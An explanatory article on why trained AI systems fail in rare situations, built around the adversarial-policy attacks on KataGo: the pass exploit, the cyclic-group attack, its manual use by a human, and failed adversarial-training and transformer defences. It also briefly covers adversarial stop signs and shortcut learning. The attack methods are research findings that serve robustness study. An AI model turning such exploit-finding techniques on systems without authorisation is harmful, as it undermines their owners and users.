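# Why trained AI systems fail in rare situations, and why the failures are slow to train away

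## What does it mean for a trained system to fail on a rare situation?

Machine learning makes software by training it instead of writing out its behaviour. The system starts as a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a training procedure changes them slightly, example after example, until the outputs are right most of the time. Such systems recognise road signs, play board games, steer cars and answer questions, in some cases better than any person. They can also fail badly in situations that were rare or absent in training, and some of these failures persist long after engineers find them and start training against them.

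The best-studied case comes from the board game Go. In 2022, researchers showed that KataGo, a freely available program stronger than the one that beat a world champion in 2016, reliably loses to a simple strategy that a human amateur can carry out. KataGo's developer has been training it against this strategy since December 2022, with partial success.

### Average risk and worst-case risk

Training needs a score. For each example, a loss function measures how wrong the system's output is: zero if it is right, more if it is worse. The situations that come up in training, together with how often each one does, make up the training distribution, and training lowers the average loss over that distribution. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, set this average beside a second quantity that ordinary training ignores:

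$$\text{average risk} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\;\ell(m_\theta(x),\,y)$$

$$\text{worst-case risk} = \sup_{(x,y)\in \mathrm{supp}(D)}\;\ell(m_\theta(x),\,y)$$

Here *x* is a situation, *y* the right answer to it, *m* the model with its parameters *θ*, *ℓ* the loss, and *D* the distribution. The symbol 𝔼 means an average weighted by how often each situation occurs, and "sup" means, roughly, the largest value over everything *D* can produce, however rarely. Frequency therefore affects only the first formula. A situation that turns up once in a million examples adds a millionth of its loss to the average, but it may alone determine the worst case. A model with low average risk can therefore do arbitrarily badly on any single point.

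The main reason not to train on the second formula is that nobody can compute it. An average is easy to estimate by running the model on held-out examples and taking the mean, but this doesn't work for a maximum, because the worst input is probably not in the sample. A brute-force search for that input would have to cover a space that grows exponentially with the number of measurements in each input. It would also require knowing the right answer for every input, which is what the model was supposed to learn.

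Researchers usually settle for a smaller problem. They take ordinary examples, search for the worst input within a small distance of each, and average the losses they find. Because the search can miss the worst input, this average can only understate the true risk. The understatement can be large. When Uesato and colleagues tried stronger searches on published defences for image classifiers, one defence's accuracy fell from 75% under the original attack to 0%.

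### One bad position in a thousand games

Suppose a Go program loses whenever one particular kind of position arises, which happens in 1 ordinary game out of 1,000, and wins every other game. If a defeat counts as a loss of 1 and a win as a loss of 0, the program's average risk is 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.001, which is a win rate of 99.9%. Its worst-case risk is 1, because an opponent who can force the position every time will win every game.

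The program is identical in both matches. If *q* is the share of games that reach the bad position, the win rate is 1 − *q*, and *q* depends heavily on the opponent. A win rate against ordinary opponents therefore measures the program and those opponents together.

Ordinary testing is also poor at finding such a weakness. A run of 100 test games has a 90% chance of containing no defeats, and a run of 1,000 still has a 37% chance. Testers need about 3,000 games for a 95% chance of seeing even one defeat, and a single defeat in that many games looks like bad luck.

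An opponent is more dangerous than any other only if they can force the game towards the bad position. This turned out to be easy against KataGo. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) reports that these positions rarely occur in human games but that a straightforward strategy reliably produces them.

One worst-case measure for games is exploitability. A policy is the learned rule by which a system chooses its actions, and its exploitability is how much it loses to the opponent best suited to beat it, compared with perfect play. Nobody can calculate this for Go, which has roughly 10^172 possible states. But any opponent that beats the program gives a lower bound on its exploitability, as Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) note in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, which first described the attack on KataGo.

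### Rare, absent and constructed cases

People use "rare situation" for at least three things, and road signs and weather are enough to show the difference.

Some rare situations appear in the training data, but not often. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) describes several unusual stop signs. A sign may be tilted or half hidden, or it may be one that a driver should ignore because it is printed on a shirt or because a traffic officer is holding it upside down. A large collection of street images may well contain a few of these, but too few to have much effect on the average error.

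Other cases are missing from the training data altogether. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) gives the example of Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes with no bad weather. A model trained only on Cityscapes first encounters fog on the road. Fog never added anything to its average loss. Fog doesn't count towards the worst-case risk as written above either, because that formula covers only what the training distribution can produce, so a worst-case guarantee over that distribution would not cover fog.

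Schmidt and colleagues define a "corner case" as one whose probability under the collected data is close to zero, which groups the upside-down stop sign with the fog. That seems fine for their purpose, which is spotting unfamiliar input. Their definition also usefully makes a corner case depend on the dataset rather than the world, so fog stops being one once the dataset has enough foggy images. They point out that an earlier scheme, with examples inspired by what people find difficult, listed traffic jams as an anomaly, although the self-driving systems that BMW and Daimler sell for limited conditions operate only in traffic jams. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024), a survey, likewise distinguishes "novel" from "rare", since a new addition to the streets can be missing from last year's data and common this year.

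Then there are cases that somebody has built. The stock example, repeated in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), is a stop sign with small, carefully chosen alterations that lead a classifier to label it a speed-limit sign. What sets this apart is the selection. The attacker picked the alteration because the system fails on it, so its frequency in past traffic is no guide to how often it will turn up tomorrow. Nor does it have to be subtle. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that a piece of malicious software has no need to resemble anything harmless, so long as the detector misses it. (An attacker can also tamper with the training data itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats that separately, as poisoning, and it is a different problem.)

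These labels overlap, because "rare" and "absent" describe the data while "constructed" describes where a case came from. The weakness in KataGo is both rare and constructed. Its author, David Wu, says in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that the troublesome shapes are probably very rare in its training rather than completely absent. An opponent who knows about them can produce one in game after game.

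### The rules of Go

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19×19 grid. Stones don't move once placed, but the opponent can capture them. A player may pass, and two passes in a row normally end the game. Whoever controls more of the board wins (American Go Association, *Rules of Go*).

In Go, stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group; diagonal contact does not count. The empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board, however large it is.

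An eye is an empty point that a group encloses. If a group has one eye, the opponent can fill all its outside liberties, then play into the eye and capture the group. If it has two, the opponent would have to fill both, but the first stone played into either eye would have no liberties and capture nothing, which makes the move an illegal suicide. A group with two eyes therefore can't be captured. Much of the skill in Go lies in judging early which groups will get two eyes and, when two groups without eyes have surrounded each other, which will run out of liberties first. In a cyclic group, the shape in the KataGo example, the chain of stones forms a large loop, usually with some of the opponent's stones inside.

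In Go, the superko rule forbids any move that would recreate an earlier whole-board position. Without a ban like this, two players could capture and recapture a single stone forever. According to KataGo's rules page, Chinese tournaments normally apply only a simple ko rule, which blocks the immediate recapture, while some online servers enforce the full superko rule.

### How a Go program learns

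*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes the neural network at the core of KataGo. The network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible next move (the raw policy) and an estimate of the chance that the player to move will win (the value estimate).

On top of the network sits a search. The program tries a promising move, then a promising reply, and so on, building a tree of possible continuations and using the value estimate to judge the positions it reaches. Each trip down the tree is a visit, and the number of visits per move measures how much looking ahead the program does. At every step of a trip it follows the move *c* with the highest total of

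$$V(c) + 1.1\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{\text{visits to all the alternatives, } c \text{ included}}}{1 + \text{visits to } c}$$

where *V* is the average value found so far beyond that move and *P* is the probability that the network gave it. The first term favours moves that have gone well. The second favours moves that the policy rates highly and the search has not yet tried much. A move with a tiny *P* gets few visits unless the search is long or the alternatives start to look bad. Search adds a great deal of strength all the same. Wang and colleagues estimated that the strongest KataGo network of 2022 played at about the level of a top-100 European player with no search, and far above the best humans with 4,096 visits per move.

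The training data come from self-play, in which the program plays both sides. Because the search usually picks better moves than the policy alone, Wu trains the policy to match the search's choices and the value estimate to predict who won the game. Each round of training improves the network, which makes the next round of searching better. Training samples positions uniformly from recent games, so each position counts in the average loss in proportion to how often the program's own play has recently reached it.

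Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further on other data, usually narrower. Wu fine-tuned a current KataGo network for a few months on games played only on the small 9×9 board, with many positions that the network had been misjudging. He reports that it got a lot better but still gave questionable evaluations in many lines of play. Fine-tuning is called adversarial training when the extra data consist of situations in which somebody has made the system fail.

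### Slow in what sense?

A system can be slow to adapt because it needs many examples, much computation, or a long time on the calendar, and it can be slow by one of these measures but fast by another. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's Go program, trained on 2,000 graphics processors for about two weeks, or some 74 processor-years. KataGo surpassed it after training for 19 days on at most 28 processors, about 1.4 processor-years. KataGo therefore took longer but used about a fiftieth of the computation. It was still slow by human standards in the number of examples it used, which was 241 million training samples from 4.2 million games. A person who played ten games a day for eighty years would play fewer than 300,000.

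Correcting a failure can be slow in calendar time or in the number of examples it takes, and the difference matters. More machines shorten the time but don't reduce the number of examples needed. If examples are scarce because the situation is rare, someone can generate them deliberately, as Wu has done with cyclic groups. Calendar time also depends on who is doing the work. Wu said in a conversation with the podcast All Things Go, adapted by Go Magic, that he spends an hour or two on KataGo in most weeks, and volunteers donate computing power to the project. A flaw that remains in such a program after a year or two is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that networks in general are hard to correct. The number of examples needed is stronger evidence. Wu's impression is that people grasp the idea of a cyclic group from a few cases, while a network has to see it in a great many variations.

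The answer also depends on what one is trying to fix. Training can remove a single known failure quickly. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested a version of KataGo that had trained on positions modelled on the original attack. The original attacking program won no games against it. They then trained the attacker further against the repaired version, using 8% of the computation used for the defence, and its win rate rose from 0% to 92% with a slight variant of the same plan.

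That can count as one flaw coming back or as a new flaw, depending on which failures are grouped together, and people group failures that look alike to them. Tseng and colleagues found that the variants of the cyclic attack look only subtly different to humans, who can defend against each about equally easily. The networks' defences, however, did not carry over smoothly from one variant to the next.

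## How did a weak player beat superhuman Go programs?

Wang and colleagues set out to beat KataGo without knowing that it had trouble with cyclic groups. They trained a second program to look for weaknesses, then studied the games it won to see how it was winning. In 2022, it first found a trick that used the rules for ending a game. It found the cyclic attack only after the team blocked that trick and started training again.

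### Training against a frozen opponent

Self-play makes a program good at beating copies of itself. The team wanted one that could beat a single opponent, so they had a new network, the adversary, play repeatedly against the victim, a copy of KataGo that did not learn from the games. The adversary learned only from its own turns, because training on KataGo's moves as well would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

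The adversary could place stones or pass, like any other player. Its only extra privilege was that it could submit any position to KataGo's network and read the output, without access to the network's parameters. Anyone who can run a copy of a program can query it this way.

The adversary used this access to predict KataGo's moves when looking ahead. Whenever an imagined line of play reached KataGo's turn, the search queried KataGo's network and drew a move from the probabilities it gave. In self-play, a program instead assumes that its opponent will choose moves the way it would itself, which would have been badly wrong here. Querying the network let the adversary explore plans that work only because KataGo answers them badly. An ordinary search would drop such plans because a sensible reply refutes them.

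This method predicts the moves KataGo would play without search. The team also wrote a version that runs KataGo's full search at each of its imagined turns, but that multiplies the computation by the number of visits in KataGo's search, so they trained with the first method.

The adversary started with random parameters and a small network, which needs about a fiftieth of the computation that KataGo's network uses to evaluate a position. At first, it would lose nearly every game to a strong opponent. It could still learn from defeats, because KataGo's training method also has the network predict details such as who will own each point of the board at the end. The team also started it against easy opponents. KataGo's developers publish old versions of its network, so the adversary first played a very early one and moved on to a later one each time its win rate passed 50%. The eleventh opponent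 was the strongest network with a reliable rating at the time, playing without search. The team then increased the opponent's search in steps, up to 131,072 visits per move, and soon raised the win rate needed to advance to 75%.

Training the adversary took about 2,223 days on a single graphics processor, compared with at least 15,881 for KataGo, so it used at most 14% as much compute. An earlier snapshot, trained with 7.6% as much compute as KataGo, already won 94% of its games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. The adversary played about 1 million games, less than 2% of KataGo's 57 million, but its games took a lot of compute because its later opponents searched so much.

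### The pass attack

When people finish a game, they agree on which stones are dead and remove them. Programs that play each other need a mechanical rule. The team used KataGo's version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, the most common rule set in its training. Under these rules, only provably dead stones are removed. Each player then scores the points their stones occupy, plus the empty regions that touch only their colour. An empty region that touches both colours counts for neither player.

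The first adversary took one corner and let KataGo take the rest of the board. It left a few stray stones there that any human would call dead, then passed. KataGo also passed, which ended the game. Because the stray stones touched KataGo's empty territory, KataGo scored no points for that territory, and the adversary won with its corner.

Training this adversary took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. In a separate sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After KataGo's last stone in these games, its network always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, and it predicted a win by 134.5 points on average. KataGo then passed and lost by an average of 86 points.

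This attack has little practical importance, because it works only under computer scoring and can't win a game scored the human way. Gleave and colleagues report that some Go players therefore doubted it was a real weakness. But the team had switched off KataGo's optional features for human-style play, so KataGo was losing under rules that it had trained on and that its settings specified. Gleave and colleagues add that the network has no built-in representation of human scoring, so its safety under human rules was largely luck.

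A better reason not to make too much of the pass attack is that a little search stops it. The adversary's win rate fell to 15% when KataGo used 8 visits per move, and the adversary could not win at all when KataGo used 32 or more. Without search, KataGo was also vulnerable to much cruder methods. Wang and colleagues wrote a program that placed stones at random around the edge of the board, and it won 45% of its games when KataGo played black.

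The team then patched KataGo by hand so that it could not pass while it had a legal move outside completely secure territory. The pass adversary lost all 1,600 games against the patched version. In ordinary play, the patched version was about as strong as the original, winning 456 of 1,000 games against it without search.

The patch created a new weakness. Go has standoffs, called seki, in which whoever moves first loses stones. The patched program sometimes had no other legal move and could not pass, so it played into the standoff and lost its stones. The team trained another adversary that won by repeatedly setting up such positions, but it lost to the unpatched KataGo.

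### A game with the cyclic attack

With passing blocked, the next adversary had to win another way. About 40% of the way through training, it was beating KataGo when KataGo played without search, by surrounding large groups that were short of liberties. Most of these groups were not rings, and the method almost never worked when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. By the halfway point, the adversary mostly used rings. Near the end of training, it began to set traps that closed many moves before the capture, which made them harder for a search to find.

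A Go expert on the team analysed one win in detail. The adversary played white against the patched KataGo, which used 1,600 visits per move.

White's opening was poor. Before move 10, KataGo, playing Black, estimated its chance of winning at above 90%, and a strong human would have been just as happy to have Black's position. At move 20, White began a small group in the upper left that was dead by normal standards. Elsewhere, White stayed close to the edges and left the centre to Black. The analyst suspected that this helped White later, because KataGo often didn't answer White's moves in areas where Black was already strong.

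Around move 74, White started to use the stones that looked dead. Over the next hundred moves or so, Black's stones formed a closed loop around them, while White built a ring around that loop. Black's loop was now caught between the white stones inside and outside it.

Black could have saved the chain at any time before move 189 and still won by a huge margin. The analyst thought that even someone who had played Go for a few months might have found the right move. But KataGo played elsewhere, and White's move 189 closed the last way out. Play went on for another 109 moves, but Black could not make up the loss.

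For most of a typical game against the adversary, KataGo puts its chance of winning above 99%. The estimate then collapses, often just one move before the adversary captures the ring. By then the position has been lost for some time. In some games the estimate swings wildly before it settles on a loss. The adversary's estimates change more slowly and are less extreme.

KataGo's average prediction error in the games it lost stays high until 40 or 50 moves from the end. Its network gives the wrong answer with near certainty, whereas a player that merely found these positions difficult would give estimates nearer to 50%. Wu suspects the network makes this error because it counts a ring's liberties more than once.

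### Win rates at different amounts of search

Wang and colleagues tested the finished adversary, which always used 600 visits per move, against KataGo at several settings. They included the unpatched program to check that the patch was not causing the losses.

| KataGo version | Visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Unpatched | No search | 1,000 | 100% |
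| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Unpatched | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Unpatched | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Unpatched | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The team estimates that this network overtakes the best humans at about 128 visits per move. The adversary still won most of the games when the network used ten million visits per move, which takes more than an hour on good consumer hardware.

More search clearly helps KataGo, since 72% is well below 97.3%. The last two rows are less certain. With only 50 games, a result of 72% is compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 83%, so increasing the search from 1 million to 10 million visits may have made no difference. The team also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits, each at its last chance to win, and gave it a billion visits. It still chose a losing move in all five.

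The adversary wins or loses by large margins. The team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists ten games against the patched program at 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight, by 47.5 to 133.5 points, and lost two, by 155.5 and 231.5. It gives up most of the board to build its trap, so it has almost nothing left when the trap fails.

The results on different board sizes are further evidence that the rings were responsible for the wins. The adversary trained on boards from 7×7 to 19×19, but it built rings only on boards of 12×12 or larger, and it won only on those boards.

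### The adversary loses to beginners

The adversary is a poor Go player. A novice on the research team played the cyclic adversary twice and won by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The team then let the public play it for a month on KGS, an online Go server. After more than 2,300 games, it ranked about 17 kyu, which is novice level.

Those tests put the adversary at a slight disadvantage, because its search still predicted the opponent's moves as if it were playing KataGo. The team doubts that a better model of the human opponents would have helped much, because the adversary had trouble even against other versions of KataGo.

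The adversary's losses to amateurs show that it did not beat KataGo by being better at Go. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary, so no single scale of playing strength can explain all three results. Wang and colleagues wanted to see this circular pattern because a team using 14% of KataGo's training computation might conceivably have found a more efficient way to train a strong Go program. They say they would hesitate to call a win by such a program an attack.

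The circle also limits the claim that KataGo is superhuman. Nobody has measured its strength at 4,096 visits in a large set of games against people. The team inferred it from matches between programs, assuming that a player who beats a strong opponent will also beat the players whom that opponent beats. That assumption holds well enough in normal games to make the estimate useful, but it fails for this adversary, so the claim covers only opponents who try to play good Go.

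### Playing the attack by hand

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert who co-wrote the paper, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games, then used it without a computer's help. He is a strong amateur, one level below the top amateur ranking according to a *Financial Times* report quoted by the American Go Association.

Pelrine's version of the attack has three steps. He first builds an inside group and allows or encourages the program to surround it. He then surrounds the program's ring of stones. Finally, he makes its capture certain before the program starts to defend it. Meanwhile, he has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

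In one game against KataGo with 100,000 visits per move, the inside group was in place by move 36. By move 95, Pelrine had arranged the stones so that filling the gap in the ring was Black's best move, and KataGo completed the ring by playing well locally. Pelrine had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210, when none of the ring's stones could escape. According to *Human games*, a page of the team's website, the network Pelrine faced in these games was one Wu had trained for a tournament, and it should have been at least as strong as the one the adversary had trained against.

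Pelrine also played JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that someone outside the team ran on KGS. It was the strongest program available there at the time, and he won 14 of 15 games against it. He then gave it a head start of three, five and finally nine extra stones, and won each time. A human professional with nine extra stones would be practically certain to beat any opponent, human or machine.

The general press covered the story in 2023. PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI in possibly the most complex board* reported that a program had found Pelrine's plan by playing more than a million games. Pelrine called the method "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn, according to Mezha.Media, which cited the *Financial Times*. Other players have since learned it and used it against several programs besides KataGo.

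### Other Go programs

The team also ran the adversary, without further training, against two other programs. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero, an open-source program, and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. One participant in an online discussion of the paper inferred from these low rates that the flaw was mostly specific to KataGo, but withdrew the claim after hearing from the people who had tested the other programs.

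One of them, Wu, entered test positions with cyclic groups into Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and read their move probabilities and value estimates. All three misjudged the positions as badly as KataGo did.

Wu thinks the adversary had low win rates against other programs mainly because it had trained only to beat KataGo. Its search predicted KataGo's replies even when it was playing a different program. Wu thinks differences in style may also matter somewhat. Building a ring takes a hundred moves or more, and strong programs differ in which of several nearly equal moves they choose, so Leela Zero could avoid the trap without its network detecting it.

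The games the adversary lost to KataGo show the same thing. The team's Go expert reviewed ten of them and found a ring, or a ring with one stone missing, in every game. In four, the adversary could have captured the ring at once or on its next turn, but did not. In the other six, KataGo broke out, usually with moves that made sense for a player who was far ahead and tidying up. An early, much weaker version of KataGo also lost less often to the later attack. The expert guesses that it made many unnecessary defensive moves, as beginners do, and that some of them happened to save the group.

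The 3.5% win rate depends on both how often the adversary manages to build the position and how badly the program judges it. The misjudgment is the flaw the programs share. Tony Wang, the paper's first author, also argued that 3.5% is high, since a player who won that share of games against the world's top-ranked human would be among the 250 best players in the world. This adversary loses to novices, and it won its games against the two programs with the cyclic attack.

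Pelrine's results are better evidence, because a person can adjust when an opponent makes an unexpected move. He beat Leela Zero when it used 100,000 visits, and won 6 of 9 games when it used 4,096. Cyclic attacks have also worked against Sai, Golaxy and FineArt, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*.

Timbers and colleagues at DeepMind had meanwhile used a similar training method against a replica of the company's AlphaZero, whose approach KataGo follows. Wang and colleagues cite win rates for this attack of 90% without search and 65% with 800 visits. They are less sure how strong the replica was, with estimates ranging from the world's top 300 to slightly above the best humans.

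### Does it count as a defeat?

The same discussion, on the forum LessWrong, began with a post claiming that strong humans could once again beat the best Go programs. A commenter found this misleading because a KataGo-style training run, rather than people, had worked out how to beat KataGo, using 7–14% of the compute used to train KataGo itself. People then used the strategy it found.

The post's author compared this to preparing for a chess match. Players study an opponent's games with a computer, and if it finds a refutation of the opponent's favourite opening and a player wins with it, nobody says that the computer won the match. The commenter was not convinced, and replied that someone who could query a perfect simulation of Magnus Carlsen millions of times would be a borderline case at best.

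The author answered that a player at the board can use only what they can remember, and nobody can memorise a tree of winning lines for every reply in Go. So whatever the computer found must be general enough for a person to apply to positions that neither of them has seen. We call that strategy when a human coach teaches it. The author allowed an exception. If the computer had found two odd opening moves after which Carlsen would have a stroke and play at random, winning that way would not really count as beating him.

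The cyclic attack seems more like a strategy. It works from many positions, against several programs, and after a nine-stone handicap, and Pelrine learned it from game records. The comparison with chess preparation fails in one respect, because Carlsen would change his opening after losing to the same idea twice. The program on KGS lost to the attack in 14 of 15 games, and its network stayed the same throughout.

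The commenter is right that the weakness was hard to find. Many enthusiasts and professionals had played and studied with KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited it this way. Finding the attack took about six processor-years of computation. But once the team published its games, anyone with Pelrine's level of skill could use the attack without further computation.

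## Why does training on common cases leave rare ones wrong?

KataGo's network misjudged large rings of stones even after tens of millions of games against itself. Such an error can survive training for a very long time because correcting it hardly changes the average loss. Networks also tend to learn a simple rule that is nearly always right before a more complicated one that is always right. Once they have learned the simple rule, little error remains to drive further learning.

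### The easy rule comes first

Suppose someone trains a network to sort photographs of birds into water birds and land birds, and most of the water birds have water behind them. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) uses this standard example to show how a classifier can do well by relying on the background and then fail on a duck standing in a field. Geirhos and colleagues named this problem shortcut learning in 2020. A shortcut is a feature that is easy to learn and predicts the answer well in training, but has no reliable connection to that answer.

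Networks also tend to learn the shortcut first. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), researchers split images by hand into the part that determines the answer and the part that only correlates with it, then tracked the network's response to each part during training. The response to the misleading part settled much faster. The paper also proves, for a simplified model, that the misleading feature dominates early training when it is strong enough and agrees with the answer often enough.

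The network is then right about ducks on ponds but wrong about ducks in fields. How further training changes it depends on how much the remaining mistakes add to the loss.

### How little a rare mistake costs

KataGo's value estimate is a forecast of who will win. A common way to score a forecast is by its loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the true result, measured in nats. The loss is 0.11 nats if the forecast gave the true result a 90% probability, 0.69 if it gave 50%, and 6.9 if it gave 0.1%.

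A confident mistake therefore costs ten times as much as a coin flip. But training averages it with everything else. Suppose the network makes this mistake in 1 position out of 1,000 and has an average loss of 0.5 nats in the others:

$$0.999 \times 0.5 + 0.001 \times 6.9 = 0.4995 + 0.0069 = 0.5064$$

The rare case accounts for about 1.4% of the total loss, so fixing it completely can lower the average loss by at most about 1.4%. If the fix also raises the loss in common positions by more than 1.4%, from 0.5 to above 0.507, the average loss rises and training selects against the fix. If the rare case occurs in only 1 position in 10,000, an increase of about 0.14% in common positions is enough to cancel the benefit.

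Fixing an error in a rare position can make forecasts worse in common ones because a network has a fixed number of parameters and layers, which limit how much it can compute (its capacity). If the correct rule for a position that occurs once in 1,000 uses some of that capacity, less is left for improving the forecasts in the other 999, where even a small improvement counts for more.

The 1.4% can make the rare case look less important than it is. Some of the loss in common positions comes from games that could go either way, and training can't remove it. If that accounts for 0.49 of the 0.5 nats, only 0.01 is left to gain in common positions, and the rare case makes up about 40% of the improvement still available. Training may therefore still correct a rare error, but it tends to do so late, after the larger gains have run out.

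Marty and colleagues make the trade-off exact for an idealised learner, which chooses the rule *p* that minimises

$$L(p) + N \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p)\right]$$

Here *L*(*p*) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, and *N* is the number of training examples. The last factor is the average number of extra bits needed per example when using the rule's forecasts instead of the true probabilities *p*\*. The formula leaves out uncertainty that no rule can remove, because it is the same for every rule. A longer rule is preferred only when there are enough examples for its better forecasts to save more bits than its extra length adds.

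In the example above, 6.9 nats is about 10 bits, so a rule that gets the rare case right saves 10 bits once in 1,000 examples, or 0.01 bits per example. If that rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe than the simple rule, it takes a million examples to save that many bits. If the case comes up only once in 100,000 examples, it takes 100 million.

Real networks are not ideal compressors, so Marty and colleagues compared the formula with trained networks. The task was to tell whether a handwritten digit was less than or greater than 5. The digit's colour was an easy but unreliable clue, and its shape was harder to use but more reliable. As the training data grew, the networks switched clues in the order the formula predicts.

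However, more data does not always help. The images also carried small watermarks, which predicted the answer well, but only in the settings the training data came from. With enough data, memorising the watermarks becomes worthwhile too, and a network that relies on them may fail in a new setting.

### Counting liberties around a ring

David Wu has proposed a simple rule that KataGo may have learned. The KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked consists mainly of convolutional layers. Each layer combines the information at every point on the board with information from the points next to it, so information moves one step per layer, which Wu compares to a game of telephone. The layers share no parameters, so the network has to learn each step separately.

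A chain's liberties are easy to count this way. Each stone passes a running total to the next. If a stone receives a count of three from its eastern neighbour and has one liberty of its own, it passes four to the west. It never passes a neighbour's count back to that neighbour. In a chain that branches but has no loops, each liberty reaches each stone by exactly one route, so the total is right.

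In a ring, the totals keep growing because the same liberties are counted repeatedly. Suppose 12 stones each have one liberty that they share with no other stone. If they form a straight row, every stone has the correct total of 12 after at most 11 layers, and the total then stops changing. If they form a ring, every stone receives one more liberty from each side at each layer, so its total after *k* layers is 1 + 2*k*, which gives 13 after 6 layers, 25 after 12, and 37 after 18. A network that counted like this would treat the ring as safe, which fits the forecasts above 99% that KataGo gave while it was being surrounded.

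To count correctly, the network would have to track where each liberty came from, or which part of the ring it had already covered. Wu argues that this takes more capacity, is harder to learn, and isn't worth learning while large rings are so rare. He estimates that these rings, excluding those that are safe for other reasons, occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years. The share of positions is even smaller, because a ring exists for only part of a game. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, should cause no trouble, because they are extremely common and a few layers can span them.

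Wu tested the idea by editing positions that the network misjudged. When he broke the ring, the error disappeared, even if the inner group was still completely surrounded. It made no difference whether most of the ring's liberties were outside it or between it and the inner group. One reader had doubted the explanation because KataGo can solve simpler problems involving liberties inside a group. Wu replied that this supported the explanation, since the network handles interior liberties well until a large ring is present.

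These edits are good evidence that the ring causes the error, but weaker evidence that the network counts liberties twice, because any rule that works on branching chains and fails on closed ones would produce the same results. Wu said in 2023 that he was more than 70% confident in the general explanation, that a convolutional network had too little data, even if the details turned out to be wrong.

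Go Magic reports that he later told All Things Go that people are not entirely sure why networks make this mistake. He also mentioned another rule that fails on rings. Players often judge an eye by the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent controls two or more of them, the eye is usually false, because the opponent can cut off some of the stones around it. In a ring, those stones may also be connected around the rest of the ring, so the cut doesn't work. A shape called the two-headed dragon survives this way with two eyes that both look false, which can fool people at first too.

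### A Go program without convolutions

If convolution is the problem, a network without it should judge rings correctly. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program built on a vision transformer, which divides the board into small patches, here two points by two. In every layer, information can pass directly between any two patches, not just between neighbours.

The team kept KataGo's inputs and output layers and replaced the part in between. They trained the program only on its own games, so it could not have picked up the flaw by copying KataGo. To save computation, they started with a 4-layer network, moved to 8 layers and then to 16, and first trained each larger network on the smaller ones' games. The training largely followed KataGo's usual recipe and took the equivalent of 563 days on one graphics processor.

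Transformers were less suited to Go. For comparison, the team trained a convolutional network with a fifth of the parameters of the 8-layer transformer, and it did about as well. With enough search, though, the final program was very strong. The team estimated its rating at 3,863 with 32,768 visits per move and 3,974 with 65,536, while the highest rating any human had reached was 3,877. It also ranked ninth on the KGS server and won two of three games against professionals.

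The game it lost also involved a rare case. Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional, opened with the "flying dagger", a notoriously complicated corner sequence, and took an early lead that the transformer never overcame. Early versions of KataGo had the same weakness, which its developers fixed by manually adding positions from the sequence to the training games. The transformer had not trained on those positions. In the rematch, Li agreed to avoid the sequence, and the transformer won.

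The program was also vulnerable to rings. The original adversary, which had trained only against convolutional networks, won 2.5% of its games when the program used 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% when the program used 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the program by hand, which the team considered the easiest of his attacks on their defended programs. In one game shown on *Vision transformer*, a page of the team's website, the program captured the group inside its ring on move 255, but the adversary then built a new group in the same space and captured the ring 80 moves later.

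The team repeated Wu's editing test on an 11×11 board. In a position that Black was winning, the program, using 512 visits, put White's chance of winning at 79.9% on average. When the team swapped a single stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%. On a board this small, it is hard to attribute the error to the ring being too large for the network to process. The program was also highly vulnerable on 13×13 boards.

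These results show that convolutional networks aren't the only ones that make this mistake. But the transformer may have learned a similar way of counting. It can send information straight across the board, but it doesn't have to, and passing totals between neighbours may still be the easiest rule to learn. Tseng and colleagues also leave open whether a much deeper transformer or some other design would avoid the problem. To reach 78%, the adversary had used more than four times as much computation as the program it beat, counting its earlier training.

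With convolution ruled out, the team names self-play as a likely remaining cause, but allows that the weakness may come from deep learning more generally. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, found the same weakness without self-play. (This Wu is not KataGo's developer.) They trained two networks on a million games between strong human players. One was purely convolutional, and the other mixed convolutional and transformer blocks. They then tested both on 24 games from the original attack:

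| Network | Error in recognising rings | Probability of a successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 2.58 | 70.44% |
| Mixed | 1.07 | 23.91% |

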